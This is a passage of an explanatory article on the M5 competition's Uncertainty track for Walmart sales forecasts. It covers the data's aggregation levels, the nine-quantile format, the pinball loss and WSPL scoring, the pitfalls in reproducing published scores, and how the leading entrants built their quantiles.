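# The M5 Competition's Quantile Forecasts of Walmart Sales and Their Use in Comparing Forecasters

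## The competition, its data and the nine quantiles entrants submitted

The M5 competition was a forecasting contest held in 2020 on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. Entrants received more than five years of daily sales records from the American retailer Walmart and had to forecast the following 28 days. In the Uncertainty track, they also showed how unsure they were by submitting nine quantiles for every sales series and every day. Each quantile is a number that sales should stay at or below with a stated probability, and these probabilities ranged from 0.5% to 99.5%. The organisers later published the 50 best-scoring entries, which statisticians now use as a source of real forecasts. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) ranks the top entrants under two loss functions, which are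 rules that turn a forecast and an outcome into a penalty, and the two rankings differ. How much such a ranking reveals about the forecasters depends partly on the loss function and partly on the quantiles they submitted.

M5 was the fifth of the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. The organisers hand out past values of many time series (measurements at regular intervals, such as units sold per day), collect forecasts, and compare them with values the forecasters had not seen. The first competition used 1,001 series. M4, in 2018, used 100,000, most of them unrelated to one another. The M5 series all came from one retailer, with product sales adding up to department and store totals, and many of the series consist largely of zeros. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2025) describes the next competition, which used financial assets instead of retail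 sales and tied the forecasts to investment decisions.

M5 had two parallel tracks on the same data. Entrants to the Accuracy track submitted point forecasts, one number per series and day. Entrants to the Uncertainty track submitted the median and the endpoints of four prediction intervals, which together make the nine quantiles. The tracks split $100,000 in prize money equally, but 5,507 teams entered the Accuracy track and far fewer entered the Uncertainty track. In *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales*, de Rezende, Egert and colleagues (2021), who finished sixth in the Uncertainty track, counted 909 participants there.

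### Dates and phases

The University of Nicosia's *M5 competition* page dates the contest from 2 March to 30 June 2020. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), the organisers' own account of the Accuracy track, gives the start as 3 March, when the training data became available. The difference does not affect the forecasts. Entrants working in the spring of 2020 were forecasting sales for the spring of 2016, using records that the organisers had truncated.

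| Part of the data | Day numbers | Dates of the sales | When entrants could see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training data | 1 to 1,913 | 29 January 2011 to 24 April 2016 | From the start |
| Validation window | 1,914 to 1,941 | 25 April to 22 May 2016 | From 1 June 2020 |
| Evaluation window | 1,942 to 1,969 | 23 May to 19 June 2016 | After the contest closed |

Until the validation phase ended on 31 May 2020, a team could submit up to five times a day. Kaggle scored each submission against the hidden sales of the validation window and posted the result on a public leaderboard. On 1 June the organisers released those 28 days of sales. Teams then had until the end of the month to refit their models on all 1,941 days and forecast the evaluation window, without a leaderboard or any other feedback. Each team could select one submission for the final ranking. If it selected none, Kaggle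 used the one with the best validation score. Makridakis and colleagues set out these rules for the Accuracy track, and the Uncertainty track followed the same two phases.

Every final score in the competition comes from a hidden 28-day evaluation window. The organisers picked this window at random from about six years of Walmart data, requiring that more than five years remain for training and that the window include at least two special events. It contains Memorial Day, part of Ramadan and the NBA finals. It runs from a Monday to a Sunday, so each day of the week occurs four times.

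### The sales and their twelve aggregation levels

The data are daily unit sales of 3,049 items in ten stores, four in California, three in Texas and three in Wisconsin. The items fall into three categories, Foods (1,437 items), Household (1,047) and Hobbies (565), which are divided into seven departments. Pairing every item with every store gives 30,490 series, the most detailed in the data. All the other series are sums of these.

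The organisers summed sales in every way the store and product groupings allow, which produced twelve aggregation levels. Makridakis and colleagues list them as follows.

| Aggregation level | Each series holds the unit sales of | Number of series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all items in all stores | 1 |
| 2 | all items in one state | 3 |
| 3 | all items in one store | 10 |
| 4 | one category in all stores | 3 |
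| 5 | one department in all stores | 7 |
| 6 | one category in one state | 9 |
| 7 | one department in one state | 21 |
| 8 | one category in one store | 30 |
| 9 | one department in one store | 70 |
| 10 | one item in all stores | 3,049 |
| 11 | one item in one state | 9,147 |
| 12 | one item in one store | 30,490 |
| Total | | 42,840 |

The aggregation levels are numbered roughly from coarse to fine, but a level doesn't always subdivide the one before it. The ten store series at aggregation level 3 and the three category series at aggregation level 4, for instance, are separate ways of dividing the same total. A jar of sauce sold in a Texas store adds one unit to twelve series, one at each aggregation level. Aggregation levels 10 to 12 contain 42,686 of the 42,840 series, and the nine coarser levels contain the other 154.

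Daily sales of one item in one store are small and irregular. About 68% of these figures are zero, according to Nasios and Vogklis (2023), in *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting*. De Rezende and colleagues sorted the 30,490 item-store series into the four demand types that inventory researchers use, and found 73% intermittent, 17% lumpy, 7% smooth and 3% erratic. The type depends on the average gap between days with a sale and on how much the quantity sold varies on those days. A series is intermittent, by the thresholds Joachimiak (2022) gives in *'M5 Forecasting' Challenges Data*, if the average gap is at least 1.32 days and the squared coefficient of variation of the quantities (their variance divided by the square of their mean) is below 0.49. Such an item sells on roughly three days in four or fewer, in fairly steady amounts. Lumpy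 series meet the same gap threshold, but their quantities vary more.

Many items came on sale after January 2011, so their series begin with runs of zeros that forecasters don't need to explain. *The Nixtlaverse* (2026), a paper on open-source forecasting software that still uses M5 as its test data, drops these opening zeros and keeps 47,649,940 daily observations at aggregation level 12, about a fifth fewer than the full grid of series and days. The remaining zeros are harder to interpret. Ziel (2021) points out in *M5 Competition Uncertainty* that a product may record no sales because nobody wanted it or because the shelf was empty.

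Entrants also received explanatory data in a price file and a calendar file. The price file gives each item's average selling price in each store for each week, with no entry for weeks when the store did not sell the item. The calendar file marks sporting, cultural, national and religious events and holidays, and flags the days on which each state's stores accept purchases under SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme. Many states pay out SNAP benefits over ten days of the month, so food sales have a monthly cycle as well as a weekly one. Both files cover the evaluation window, so entrants knew the prices for the days they were forecasting. A retailer planning its own prices would also have this information, but an outside analyst usually would not.

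### Quantiles, distribution functions and prediction intervals

Let *Y* be the number of units that a series will record on some future day. The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, gives for each value *y* the probability that the outcome is at or below it:

*F*(*y*) = P(*Y* ≤ *y*).

It climbs from 0 to 1 as *y* grows. For unit sales it climbs in steps, because nobody buys half a jar.

A quantile reverses the question. It starts from a probability *p*, the probability level, and returns the smallest value at which the CDF has reached it:

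*q*(*p*) = the smallest *y* for which *F*(*y*) ≥ *p*.

If an item sells nothing on a given day with probability 0.3, one unit with probability 0.4 and two units with probability 0.3, its CDF is 0.3 at zero, 0.7 at one and 1 at two. The quantile at probability level 0.25 is therefore 0, the median (probability level 0.5) is 1, and the quantile at 0.75 is 2. A quantile forecast is an estimate of such a quantile, made before that day.

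A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. sktime, a Python library for time series, defines it in its documentation simply as a pair of end points with the right probability between them, and many pairs satisfy that. The M5 organisers wanted *central* intervals, which leave the same probability outside on each side. A central interval with coverage *c* leaves (1 − *c*)/2 below and (1 − *c*)/2 above, so its end points are the quantiles at the probability levels (1 − *c*)/2 and (1 + *c*)/2. That turns the organisers' request into nine probability levels:

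| Requested | Probability left outside on each side | Resulting probability levels |
|---|---|---|
| Median | | 0.5 |
| 50% interval | 25% | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| 67% interval | 16.5% | 0.165 and 0.835 |
| 95% interval | 2.5% | 0.025 and 0.975 |
| 99% interval | 0.5% | 0.005 and 0.995 |

Two invented forecasts serve as running examples. Forecast A is for sales of one item in one store on one day, and Forecast B is for total sales in one store on the same day.

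| Probability level | Forecast A (units) | Forecast B (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 3,200 |
| 0.025 | 0 | 3,400 |
| 0.165 | 0 | 3,750 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 3,850 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4,100 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 4,350 |
| 0.835 | 3 | 4,450 |
| 0.975 | 6 | 4,900 |
| 0.995 | 9 | 5,200 |

Forecast B has a median of 4,100 units, a 50% interval from 3,850 to 4,350, and a 95% interval from 3,400 to 4,900. The 99% interval extends 1,100 units above the median and 900 below it, so the forecaster thinks sales on a very good day could be slightly further from the median than sales on a very bad day.

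Forecast A has a 0.25 quantile of 0 and a median of 1, so it puts the chance of selling nothing at 25% or more but below 50%. Its 50% interval runs from 0 to 2, but it gives that range a probability of at least 75%, because sales cannot fall below zero. Likewise, it gives its 95% interval, 0 to 6, a probability of at least 97.5%. For slow-selling items, the percentages in the intervals' names are minimums, and a good forecast's intervals will contain more outcomes than those percentages suggest. Anyone who checks the M5 intervals by counting the outcomes inside them has to allow for this, or careful forecasters will look too cautious.

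### The submission file

A submission is a large table with one row for each series at each of the nine probability levels. The first column identifies the series and the level, and the next 28 columns hold the quantile forecasts for the 28 days in order. For example, one row might contain the 0.975 quantiles for a single food item in a single Texas store from 23 May to 19 June 2016.

With 42,840 series and nine probability levels, one window takes 385,560 rows, and with 28 days in each row it takes

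42,840 × 9 × 28 = 10,795,680 numbers.

The validation window needed rows of the same form, so a file covering both windows had twice as many rows as a file covering one. Nearly all the numbers are forecasts for individual items. The 154 series at aggregation levels 1 to 9 account for only 38,808 of the numbers in each window, and de Rezende and colleagues describe levels 10 to 12 as the bulk of their work.

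The Accuracy file was far smaller. It covered only the 30,490 series at aggregation level 12, and the organisers added these forecasts up to obtain every other point forecast. (Nasios and Vogklis, who entered both tracks, describe this rule as applying to the whole competition, but it belongs to the Accuracy track.) Makridakis and colleagues explain that they wanted the forecasts to be coherent, meaning that forecasts for the parts sum to the forecast for the whole. This can work for forecasts of the mean, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, but quantiles do not generally add up in this way. Suppose each of two stores independently sells no units of an item with probability 0.7 and one unit with probability 0.3. The median for each store is 0, but the probability that neither sells a unit is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, just under half, so the median of their combined sales is 1. Uncertainty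 entrants therefore had to supply quantiles for all 42,840 series, and the format did not require the quantiles for a state to agree with those for its stores.

### What nine quantiles per day leave open

In *The M5 uncertainty competition*, the organisers' results paper for this track, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) write that the nine quantiles can "sufficiently describe" the complete distributions of future sales. This is a fair working claim, with some gaps, for a single series on a single day, but it is too strong for anything that spans several days.

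Suppose a submission gives Forecast B for each of seven consecutive days, and a manager wants a 95% interval for the week's total sales. If daily sales rise and fall exactly together, the daily quantiles add up to the weekly ones, and the interval runs from 23,800 to 34,300 units, a width of 10,500. If daily sales are independent, high and low days partly cancel, and the width is only about √7 times that of a single day, or about 4,000 units. The submission would be the same in both cases, so a forecaster who understood how one day's sales depend on the last had no way to show it.

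Some entrants modelled how sales on one day related to sales on the next, but could not submit that information. De Rezende and colleagues simulated 10,000 possible 28-day sales paths for each item in each store, with each simulated day feeding into the next. Such paths can be used to estimate the distribution of a week's sales, or the chance that a given stock runs out before the next delivery. The submission file accepted only nine quantiles per day, so the team reduced the paths to those.

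A submission gives only weak evidence of whether the forecaster expected items to move together on the same day. It includes quantiles for a store's total as well as for each item, and a wide interval for the total with narrow intervals for the items could reflect that expectation. But the forecaster may also have estimated the total separately. De Rezende and colleagues summed their simulated paths, treating the stores as independent, to get aggregation levels 10 and 11, but they fitted aggregation levels 1 to 9 separately, each series on its own sales history. The spread of their store totals therefore doesn't show whether they expected the items to move together.

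The nine quantiles also don't determine the shape of the distribution between them. Their probability levels are unevenly spaced, with 25% of the probability between 0.25 and the median, another 25% between the median and 0.75, and 14% in each of the stretches from 0.025 to 0.165 and from 0.835 to 0.975. Forecast B puts 25% of its probability between 3,850 and 4,100 units but doesn't specify how it is spread within that range. When counts are small, the probability of a single value can be largely undetermined. In Forecast A, the CDF at zero may be anything from 0.25 to just under 0.5, and the CDF at one unit anything from 0.5 to just under 0.75. The chance of selling exactly one unit is the difference between the two, so it may be close to zero or close to one half. This doesn't matter for a loss function that uses only the nine quantiles, as the official M5 score does. Buchweitz and colleagues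 used a loss function that needs the whole distribution, so they first had to convert the quantiles into fuller distributions.

The nine quantiles don't show how the outermost 0.5% of probability on each side is distributed. This hardly matters at the lower end for slow sellers, because sales can't fall below zero, but it can matter at the upper end. Suppose two forecasts are identical except that one puts its top 0.5% of probability on 10 units and the other puts it on 200. Their nine quantiles are the same, but their means differ by 0.95 units a day, which is a large difference for an item with a median of 1. The evaluation window contains 30,490 × 28 = 853,720 outcomes at aggregation level 12, and even under perfect forecasts up to about 4,300 of them would be expected to land above the highest quantile. The submitted quantiles don't show whether a forecaster expected a modest overshoot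 or a bulk purchase on those days.

A forecaster who has the full distribution for each day can do more than one who has only quantiles. Ziel gives the example of combining two days' distributions into the distribution of their sum, assuming the days are independent. Users of the M5 file have to make that assumption too, but first they have to invent the parts of each distribution that the quantiles do not determine.

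### What the organisers released

After the contest, the organisers made most of the material public. Their GitHub repository, Mcompetitions' *M5-methods*, links to the sales data with the hidden windows filled in, the calendar, promotion and price files, and the weights that determine how much each series counts in the official scores. It also holds the winners' code. For the Uncertainty track, the release includes the complete submissions of the top 50 entries, a table of their scores and ranks under the official weighted scaled pinball loss (WSPL), and R code for recomputing the scores by series, forecast day and aggregation level. Readers can therefore check a published score from the raw quantiles or replace the official loss function with another.

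The collection includes the 50 entries and quantile forecasts from six simple methods, which the organisers ran themselves as benchmarks that a serious entry should beat. Naive starts from the last observed value, and sNaive from the value on the same weekday a week earlier. SES, or simple exponential smoothing, uses an average that gives recent days more weight, and ETS adds trends and seasons to it. ARIMA predicts each value from earlier values and earlier errors, and Kernel smooths the record of past sales into a distribution. The 50 entries were chosen because they scored well, and the organisers did not release the submissions of the other 850 or so teams, so the benchmarks are the only weak forecasts in the collection.

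## Scoring a submission

The official score of the Uncertainty track is the weighted scaled pinball loss (WSPL), a single number calculated from the 10,795,680 quantile forecasts for the evaluation window. Lower scores are better. Each forecast receives a penalty called the pinball loss. For each series, the organisers averaged these penalties over days and probability levels, then divided the result by a measure of how much the series normally moves from day to day. They then combined the series using weights based on dollar sales.

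### The pinball loss

Let *q* be the quantile forecast at probability level *p*, and *y* the number of units sold. The pinball loss is

*p* × (*y* − *q*) if *y* is at or above *q*,

(1 − *p*) × (*q* − *y*) if *y* is below *q*.

At the median, each unit of error adds 0.5 to the penalty, whether sales are above or below the forecast. At probability level 0.975, each unit of sales above the forecast adds 0.975 and each unit below it adds 0.025, a ratio of 39 to 1. At 0.995, the ratio is 199 to 1.

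These unequal penalties make the true quantile the best forecast. Suppose a forecaster raises *q* from a whole number *k* to *k* + 1. If sales turn out to be *k* or fewer, which happens with probability *F*(*k*), the loss rises by 1 − *p*. Otherwise it falls by *p*. The expected change is

(1 − *p*) × *F*(*k*) − *p* × (1 − *F*(*k*)) = *F*(*k*) − *p*.

Raising the forecast from *k* to *k* + 1 therefore lowers the expected loss as long as *F*(*k*) is below *p*, so the best forecast is the first value where the CDF reaches *p*, which is the quantile. (If *F*(*k*) equals *p* exactly, *k* and *k* + 1 have the same expected loss.) The same result holds for continuous outcomes, and *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (2026) calls the pinball loss the canonical loss for quantile regression, the standard method of fitting quantiles to data.

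The item from the previous section sells no units with probability 0.3, one with probability 0.4 and two with probability 0.3. At probability level 0.75, forecasts of 0, 1, 2 and 3 units have expected losses of 0.75, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.50. The loss is lowest at 2, the true quantile. It is still above zero because sales vary even when the forecaster knows their distribution exactly, so no entrant could expect a WSPL near zero.

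Forecast A, the running example for one item in one store, gives these losses on a day when three units sell and on a day when none do:

| Probability level | Forecast A (units) | Loss if 3 units sell | Loss if none sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 0.025 | 0 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 0.165 | 0 | 0.495 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.750 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
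| 0.835 | 3 | 0 | 0.495 |
| 0.975 | 6 | 0.075 | 0.150 |
| 0.995 | 9 | 0.030 | 0.045 |
| Sum | | 3.190 | 1.690 |
| Mean | | 0.354 | 0.188 |

The losses are easier to interpret in pairs. For a central interval with coverage *c*, the losses of the two end points add up to

(1 − *c*)/2 × the width of the interval + the distance by which the outcome falls outside it.

Forecast A's 50% interval runs from 0 to 2. When three units sell, its loss is 0.25 × 2 for the width plus 1 for the miss. The total is 1.5, the sum of the two 0.750 entries in the table. Multiplying this sum by 2/(1 − *c*) gives the interval score, another common loss. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (Corani, Damato and colleagues, 2026) defines both the interval score and the pinball loss.

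Making the outer intervals much too wide, out of caution about rare surges, adds little to a forecaster's loss. If the forecaster had put the 0.995 quantile at 19 units instead of 9, the mean loss on an ordinary day would have risen by less than 0.006. Overconfidence adds a lot to the loss, but only on the few days when a surge comes.

### From pinball losses to the WSPL

Three formulas turn the pinball losses into the official score. HKUST's *M5 Forecasting* (2024), a course handout from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, restates the organisers' versions. In words, they are:

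1. The scale of a series = the average absolute change in sales from one day to the next over its training history.
2. The scaled pinball loss of a series at one probability level = its average pinball loss over the 28 days, divided by the scale.
3. WSPL = the sum over all 42,840 series of the series' weight × the average of its nine scaled pinball losses.

The scale is also the average error of forecasting that tomorrow's sales will equal today's. Since the pinball loss at the median is half the absolute error, a scaled loss of 0.5 at the median means that the forecaster's average error over the window equaled the average day-to-day change in the past.

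The handout's formula counts the training history from the first day of the sample, but many items came on sale later. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023), which follows the M5 set-up, specifies that the scale covers only the period from an item's first non-zero sale to the end of the training data, including any zeros in that period.

In an invented example, an item records six zeros before its launch and then sells 2, 0, 1, 0, 0, 3 and 1 units. The six changes after the first sale are 2, 1, 1, 0, 3 and 2, so the scale is 9/6 = 1.5. Including the zeros before the launch would give twelve changes that sum to 11, and a scale of 0.92. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) words the rule differently again and calculates the denominator "only for periods with non-zero demand". Read literally, this keeps only the days with sales of 2, 1, 3 and 1,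 and the scale becomes 1.67. For an item that sells one unit at a time, every change between selling days would be zero, so calculating the loss would mean dividing by zero.

The weights come from revenue. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, write the weight of a series as

1/12 × (dollar sales of the series) / (dollar sales of all series at one aggregation level),

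where dollar sales are units multiplied by price over the last 28 days of the training data. For the final scores, those are days 1,914 to 1,941. All twelve aggregation levels have the same dollar total, so the weights within each of them add up to 1/12.

Suppose an entrant submits Forecast A for all 28 days, and the item sells nothing on 14 days and three units on the other 14. The average pinball loss is (0.188 + 0.354)/2 = 0.271. With a scale of 1.5 units, the scaled loss is 0.181. Assume that sales of the item totaled $80 in the last 28 days of training and that sales of all items in all stores totaled $4 million. The item's weight is 1/12 × 80/4,000,000, or about 0.0000017, and it adds about 0.0000003 to the entrant's WSPL. The single series for all Walmart sales has a weight of 1/12, which is 50,000 times the item's weight.

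### What the scaling and the weights do

Without scaling, losses on large series would far outweigh those on small ones. If 4,500 units sell on a day covered by Forecast B, which is for a whole store, the nine losses average 76.4, more than 200 times Forecast A's average of 0.354 when three units sell. If the store's sales usually change by 500 units from one day to the next, its scaled loss is 0.153, compared with 0.236 for the item. Scaling makes the two losses comparable, and neither scaled loss would change if sales were counted in dozens instead of single units.

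The scale works poorly for very slow sellers. An item that sells one unit on one day in fifty, at random, has a scale of about 0.04, so each unit of error is multiplied by about 25. Corani and colleagues warn that the M5 scale might inflate the influence of the most intermittent series for this reason. The dollar weights in the official score largely offset this, because such items earn little. Using the scale without the weights removes that protection. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* does this, giving every series the same weight while still calling the result WSPL, so its scores can't be compared with those of the competition.

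The choice of scale may matter less than these examples suggest. Corani and colleagues compared two standard distributions for count data, the Poisson and the negative binomial (which allows for more spikes in demand), on the 30,490 item-store series. They scaled the losses in three ways, dividing by the M5 scale, by average sales, or by the loss of a simple reference forecast on the training data. The same model had the lower average scaled loss each time. However, choosing between two models is an easier test than ranking 50 strong entries.

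Dollar weights favour series with high revenue. An item that sells ten units a day at $1 has the same weight as one that sells one unit a day at $10. According to the HKUST handout, dollar sales are used because they are an objective proxy for what a series is worth to the company. The proxy measures revenue, not profit, and covers only four weeks. An item that was out of stock for those four weeks has a weight of zero at aggregation level 12, even if it sells well in the evaluation window. Because the losses are scaled before they are weighted, a difference of 0.01 in WSPL between two entrants doesn't correspond to any number of dollars. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that an unscaled, price-weighted absolute error would have a direct meaning in dollars.

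The scaling and weighting do not change which forecast is best for a given series. The scales and weights depend only on data from before the evaluation window, so the WSPL is a sum of pinball losses multiplied by fixed positive numbers (or zero, for a series without recent revenue). The expected score is therefore lowest when every quantile forecast is the true quantile. If the losses were divided by sales in the evaluation window instead, errors would count for more when sales turned out low, and entrants would gain by forecasting below the true quantiles. The weights do affect which series most deserve an entrant's effort and how much errors in each series affect the ranking.

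Averaging the losses takes their size into account. Ranking the entrants on each series and averaging the ranks would not, although it needs no scale. Corani and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation where the outcomes followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. One forecaster used the true distribution and the other used one that was too narrow, with standard deviation 0.85. They scored the 0.99 quantile on 100,000 test sets of 28 observations, the length of the M5 window. The narrow forecaster had the better average rank, 1.42 against 1.58, but the higher average loss, 0.06 against 0.05. Most test sets contained no outcome above either forecast, and on those the narrow forecaster had a slightly lower loss. The large losses came from the few test sets that did contain one, and they raised the narrow forecaster's average above the other's.

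The formula weights the nine probability levels equally, but the extreme levels affect the score less because their pinball losses are small. In the entry by de Rezende and colleagues, the four outermost levels (0.005, 0.025, 0.975 and 0.995) produced about 11% of the total loss, while the three from 0.25 to 0.75 produced 60%. An entrant could therefore forecast the tails of the distribution poorly and still score well.

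### How 154 series received three quarters of the weight

Each of the twelve aggregation levels has equal weight in the WSPL, regardless of how many series it contains. Levels 1 to 9 therefore receive 75% of the weight, although they contain only 154 of the 42,840 series (0.4%). The other three levels share the remaining 25%, with 8.3% going to the item-store series.

If every series counted equally, the nine coarser aggregation levels would have almost no influence, and the score would mostly measure forecasts of single items. The organisers also wanted good forecasts of totals. Because the score covers both, the order of two entrants can change depending on which aggregation levels a reader cares about. The entry by de Rezende and colleagues finished sixth overall but had the best score at aggregation level 12.

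Two of the organisers' benchmarks show the reversal in numbers. De Rezende and colleagues report their own score at each aggregation level and its percentage improvement over each benchmark, from which the benchmarks' scores can be worked out approximately:

| Average scaled loss | sNaive | SES |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation levels 1 to 9 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Aggregation levels 10 to 12 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
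| Aggregation level 12 only | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| All twelve (WSPL) | 0.26 | 0.39 |

sNaive scores much better than SES overall but worse at aggregation level 12, probably because of the weekly cycle. Store and department totals rise and fall with the day of the week. SES forecasts have no weekly pattern, whereas sNaive forecasts repeat the previous week's. For a single item that sells every few days, last Tuesday's sales are mostly chance, so the smoothed average from SES is a better guide.

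Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, found a similar reversal for point forecasts. They tested a range of methods on the M5 data, including one that repeats the value from the same season a year earlier and adjusts it for recent growth. That method ranked first for total sales and last for the individual series. They had seen nearly the same reversal in their own firm's data on 1,887 business customers, where the method ranked second of 19 on the total but 23rd of 25 on individual customers. Because large customers have more influence on total sales, they reran the customer ranking with each customer weighted by its volume, and the method rose only to 20th. Dollar weights alone are therefore unlikely to make a ranking of single items resemble a ranking of totals.

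Which ranking is more useful depends on the decision. De Rezende and colleagues argue that the item-store series matter most for restocking shelves, which is reasonable, though they also ranked first on those series. Someone planning a department's budget would care more about aggregation level 5 or 9. The WSPL combines the levels in fixed proportions that probably don't match any single user's needs.

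### Reproducing a published score

Anyone rescoring the published entries, with the official loss or a different one, should first reproduce an official score. The calculation is simple, but several mistakes give wrong scores that look plausible.

One mistake is to use the wrong weights file. The Mcompetitions repository has separate data and weights for the validation and evaluation phases. The validation weights are based on dollar sales from days 1,886 to 1,913, and the evaluation weights on dollar sales from days 1,914 to 1,941. Most items' shares of revenue change only slightly in a month, so the wrong file can shift a score by so little that the error looks like rounding.

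Confusing the validation and evaluation phases is more serious, and some popular tools cover only one of them. The Python package *m5-wrmsse* calculates the score shown on Kaggle's public leaderboard, which used the validation window. Nixtla's *M5*, the documentation for another Python tool, lists a separate option for the validation set. The R package *M5 Walmart Challenge Data* loads the evaluation data and weights in a single call, which avoids one source of confusion.

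*m5-wrmsse* and Nixtla's evaluator, both built for the Accuracy track, start from the 30,490 item-store forecasts, and Nixtla's sums them to obtain the aggregate forecasts. Quantiles can't be summed this way, so a scorer has to use all 42,840 submitted series.

The scaling period can start too early or end too soon. Including the zeros from before an item's launch makes its scale too small and its loss too large, roughly doubling the loss for an item launched halfway through the record. Stopping at day 1,913 instead of day 1,941 leaves out 28 days of training data, which hardly matters for an item with five years of sales but can matter for one launched in the spring of 2016. Copying the formula printed by Nasios and Vogklis would also give the wrong period, because the sum in its denominator runs from day 2 to day 2 instead of to the last day of training.

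Some authors define the loss with an extra factor of two. Corani and colleagues do this so that averaging the loss over all probability levels gives the continuous ranked probability (CRP) loss. The extra factor doubles every score but leaves rankings unchanged.

Comparing only the final number can hide these errors, since two of them may partly cancel. A comparison by aggregation level is more informative, because each mistake leaves a different pattern:

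| Mistake | Aggregation level 1 | Aggregation level 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from the wrong phase | No change | Small change in either direction |
| Zeros before launch included in the scale | No change | Score too high |
| Scale stops at day 1,913 | Very small change | Small change, larger for new items |
| Sales or forecasts from the wrong window | Wrong | Wrong |
| Loss defined with a factor of two | Exactly doubled | Exactly doubled |

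Aggregation level 1 is a useful reference point because it contains only one series, which has all of that level's weight in either phase and no launch date to account for. If its score matches but the score for aggregation level 12 doesn't, the error is probably in the weights or the start of the scaling period. As a further check, the weights should add up to 1 over all 42,840 series, or to 1 within each aggregation level if the scorer averages the twelve results afterwards.

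The scores reported by de Rezende and colleagues are a good test case for a scoring calculation. Their entry's scores at the twelve aggregation levels range from 0.081 for total sales to 0.304 for single items across all stores. The unweighted average of the twelve is 0.162, the entry's official WSPL, and its scores at the nine probability levels have the same average. Anyone who reproduces all 21 scores from the submitted quantiles has the right sales, weights and scales. Repeating the check with one of the organisers' benchmarks can catch a mistake that doesn't affect this entry's scores.

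## How entrants made their quantiles and how well they scored

The winning team, Everyday Low SPLices, had a WSPL of 0.154, about 25% lower than the organisers' best benchmark. Like many other leading teams, it used gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method. The sixth-placed team came within about 5% of that score using a statistical model with three fitted parameters per series, and it beat every other entry on single items in single stores.

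### Two routes to nine quantiles

A forecaster can predict each of the nine quantiles directly, or predict a whole distribution and calculate the quantiles from it. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020), a pre-M5 review of past contests, expected entrants to adapt boosted trees and neural networks in one of these two ways.

The direct way to forecast a quantile is to train a model to minimise the pinball loss at one probability level. Gradient boosting builds a forecast from hundreds of small decision trees, which split the data by features such as last month's average sales. Each new tree corrects the forecast made by the trees before it. At probability level *p*, the correction is *p* wherever sales exceeded the current forecast and −(1 − *p*) wherever they fell below it. The corrections cancel out when a share *p* of the outcomes lies below the forecast, as a quantile requires. At 0.975,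 one upward correction of 0.975 balances 39 downward corrections of 0.025.

This route needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it requires nine models, one for each probability level, or 108 if the forecaster also fits each aggregation level separately. Data for the extreme quantiles are also scarce. An item with a full history of 1,941 days has only about ten days above its 0.995 quantile, so forecasters have to pool many items to estimate it.

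Models trained separately for each quantile don't constrain one another, so the predicted 0.995 quantile can be lower than the 0.975 quantile. *Learning Quantile Functions without Quantile Crossing* (2021) describes this as a common problem when a model predicts several quantiles at once. In the lecture *Number One at the SKU Level in the M5 Forecasting Competition*, Vermorel, the head of the supply-chain software company Lokad, calls it inconsequential because forecasters can put the values back in order.

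In the distribution approach, the forecaster picks a family of distributions and estimates its parameters. The quantiles cannot cross, and the same model gives a quantile at any probability level. But the quantiles can be wrong if the family has the wrong shape. A Poisson distribution, for example, has a variance equal to its mean. If it were fitted to the store in Forecast B, with a mean of 4,100 units, it would have a standard deviation of 64 and a 95% interval from about 3,975 to 4,225. Forecast B's own interval is much wider, from 3,400 to 4,900.

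An experiment by Januschowski, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting with trees*, shows how much the shape can matter. They ran DeepAR, a neural network that outputs the parameters of a distribution, on the item-store series. With its default, Student's *t* distribution, its average quantile loss was 0.440. With a negative binomial distribution, which covers only whole numbers from zero up, the loss fell to 0.347. At probability level 0.995, it fell from 0.310 to 0.074. MQCNN, a neural network that predicts quantiles directly, scored 0.351. The choice of distribution therefore made a much larger difference than the choice of route. (These losses use a different weighting from the WSPL, so they aren't comparable with the official scores.)

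Many entrants made a point forecast and used its past errors to estimate the spread. For example, if sales exceeded past forecasts by more than two units in 2.5% of cases, the 0.975 quantile is the new forecast plus two units. Januschowski and colleagues report that the top competitors who used trees relied on either past errors or the pinball loss, and that none fitted a parametric distribution with trees.

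### The winner, Everyday Low SPLices

The winners, Lainder and Wolfinger, used LightGBM, Microsoft's free software for gradient boosting. In *Forecasting with gradient boosted trees* (2022), they credit their success in M5 and other competitions to their methods of cross-validation, data augmentation and parameter tuning. Their code is publicly available in truefit-ai's *Winning Solution for the M5 Competition for Uncertainty Forecasting*.

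Cross-validation estimates how well a model will do on new data. The forecaster divides the history into *k* blocks, trains on all but one, tests on the remaining block, and repeats this for each block. With sales data, this can make a model look better than it is, because a training day shortly after the test block may have a feature, such as average sales over the previous 28 days, that includes some of the sales the model is supposed to predict. Lainder and Wolfinger list purged *k*-fold cross-validation among their methods. Purging removes training days close enough to the test block to share information with it.

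Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training data. Vermorel notes that it is common in deep learning but was unusual for boosted trees, and Lokad describes the winning trees as "range-augmented". The term suggests that the team rescaled series to other ranges of sales. That would help because trees extrapolate poorly beyond the sales volumes in their training data. Copies at higher and lower volumes would give the model examples of the same weekly pattern at volumes missing from the original data.

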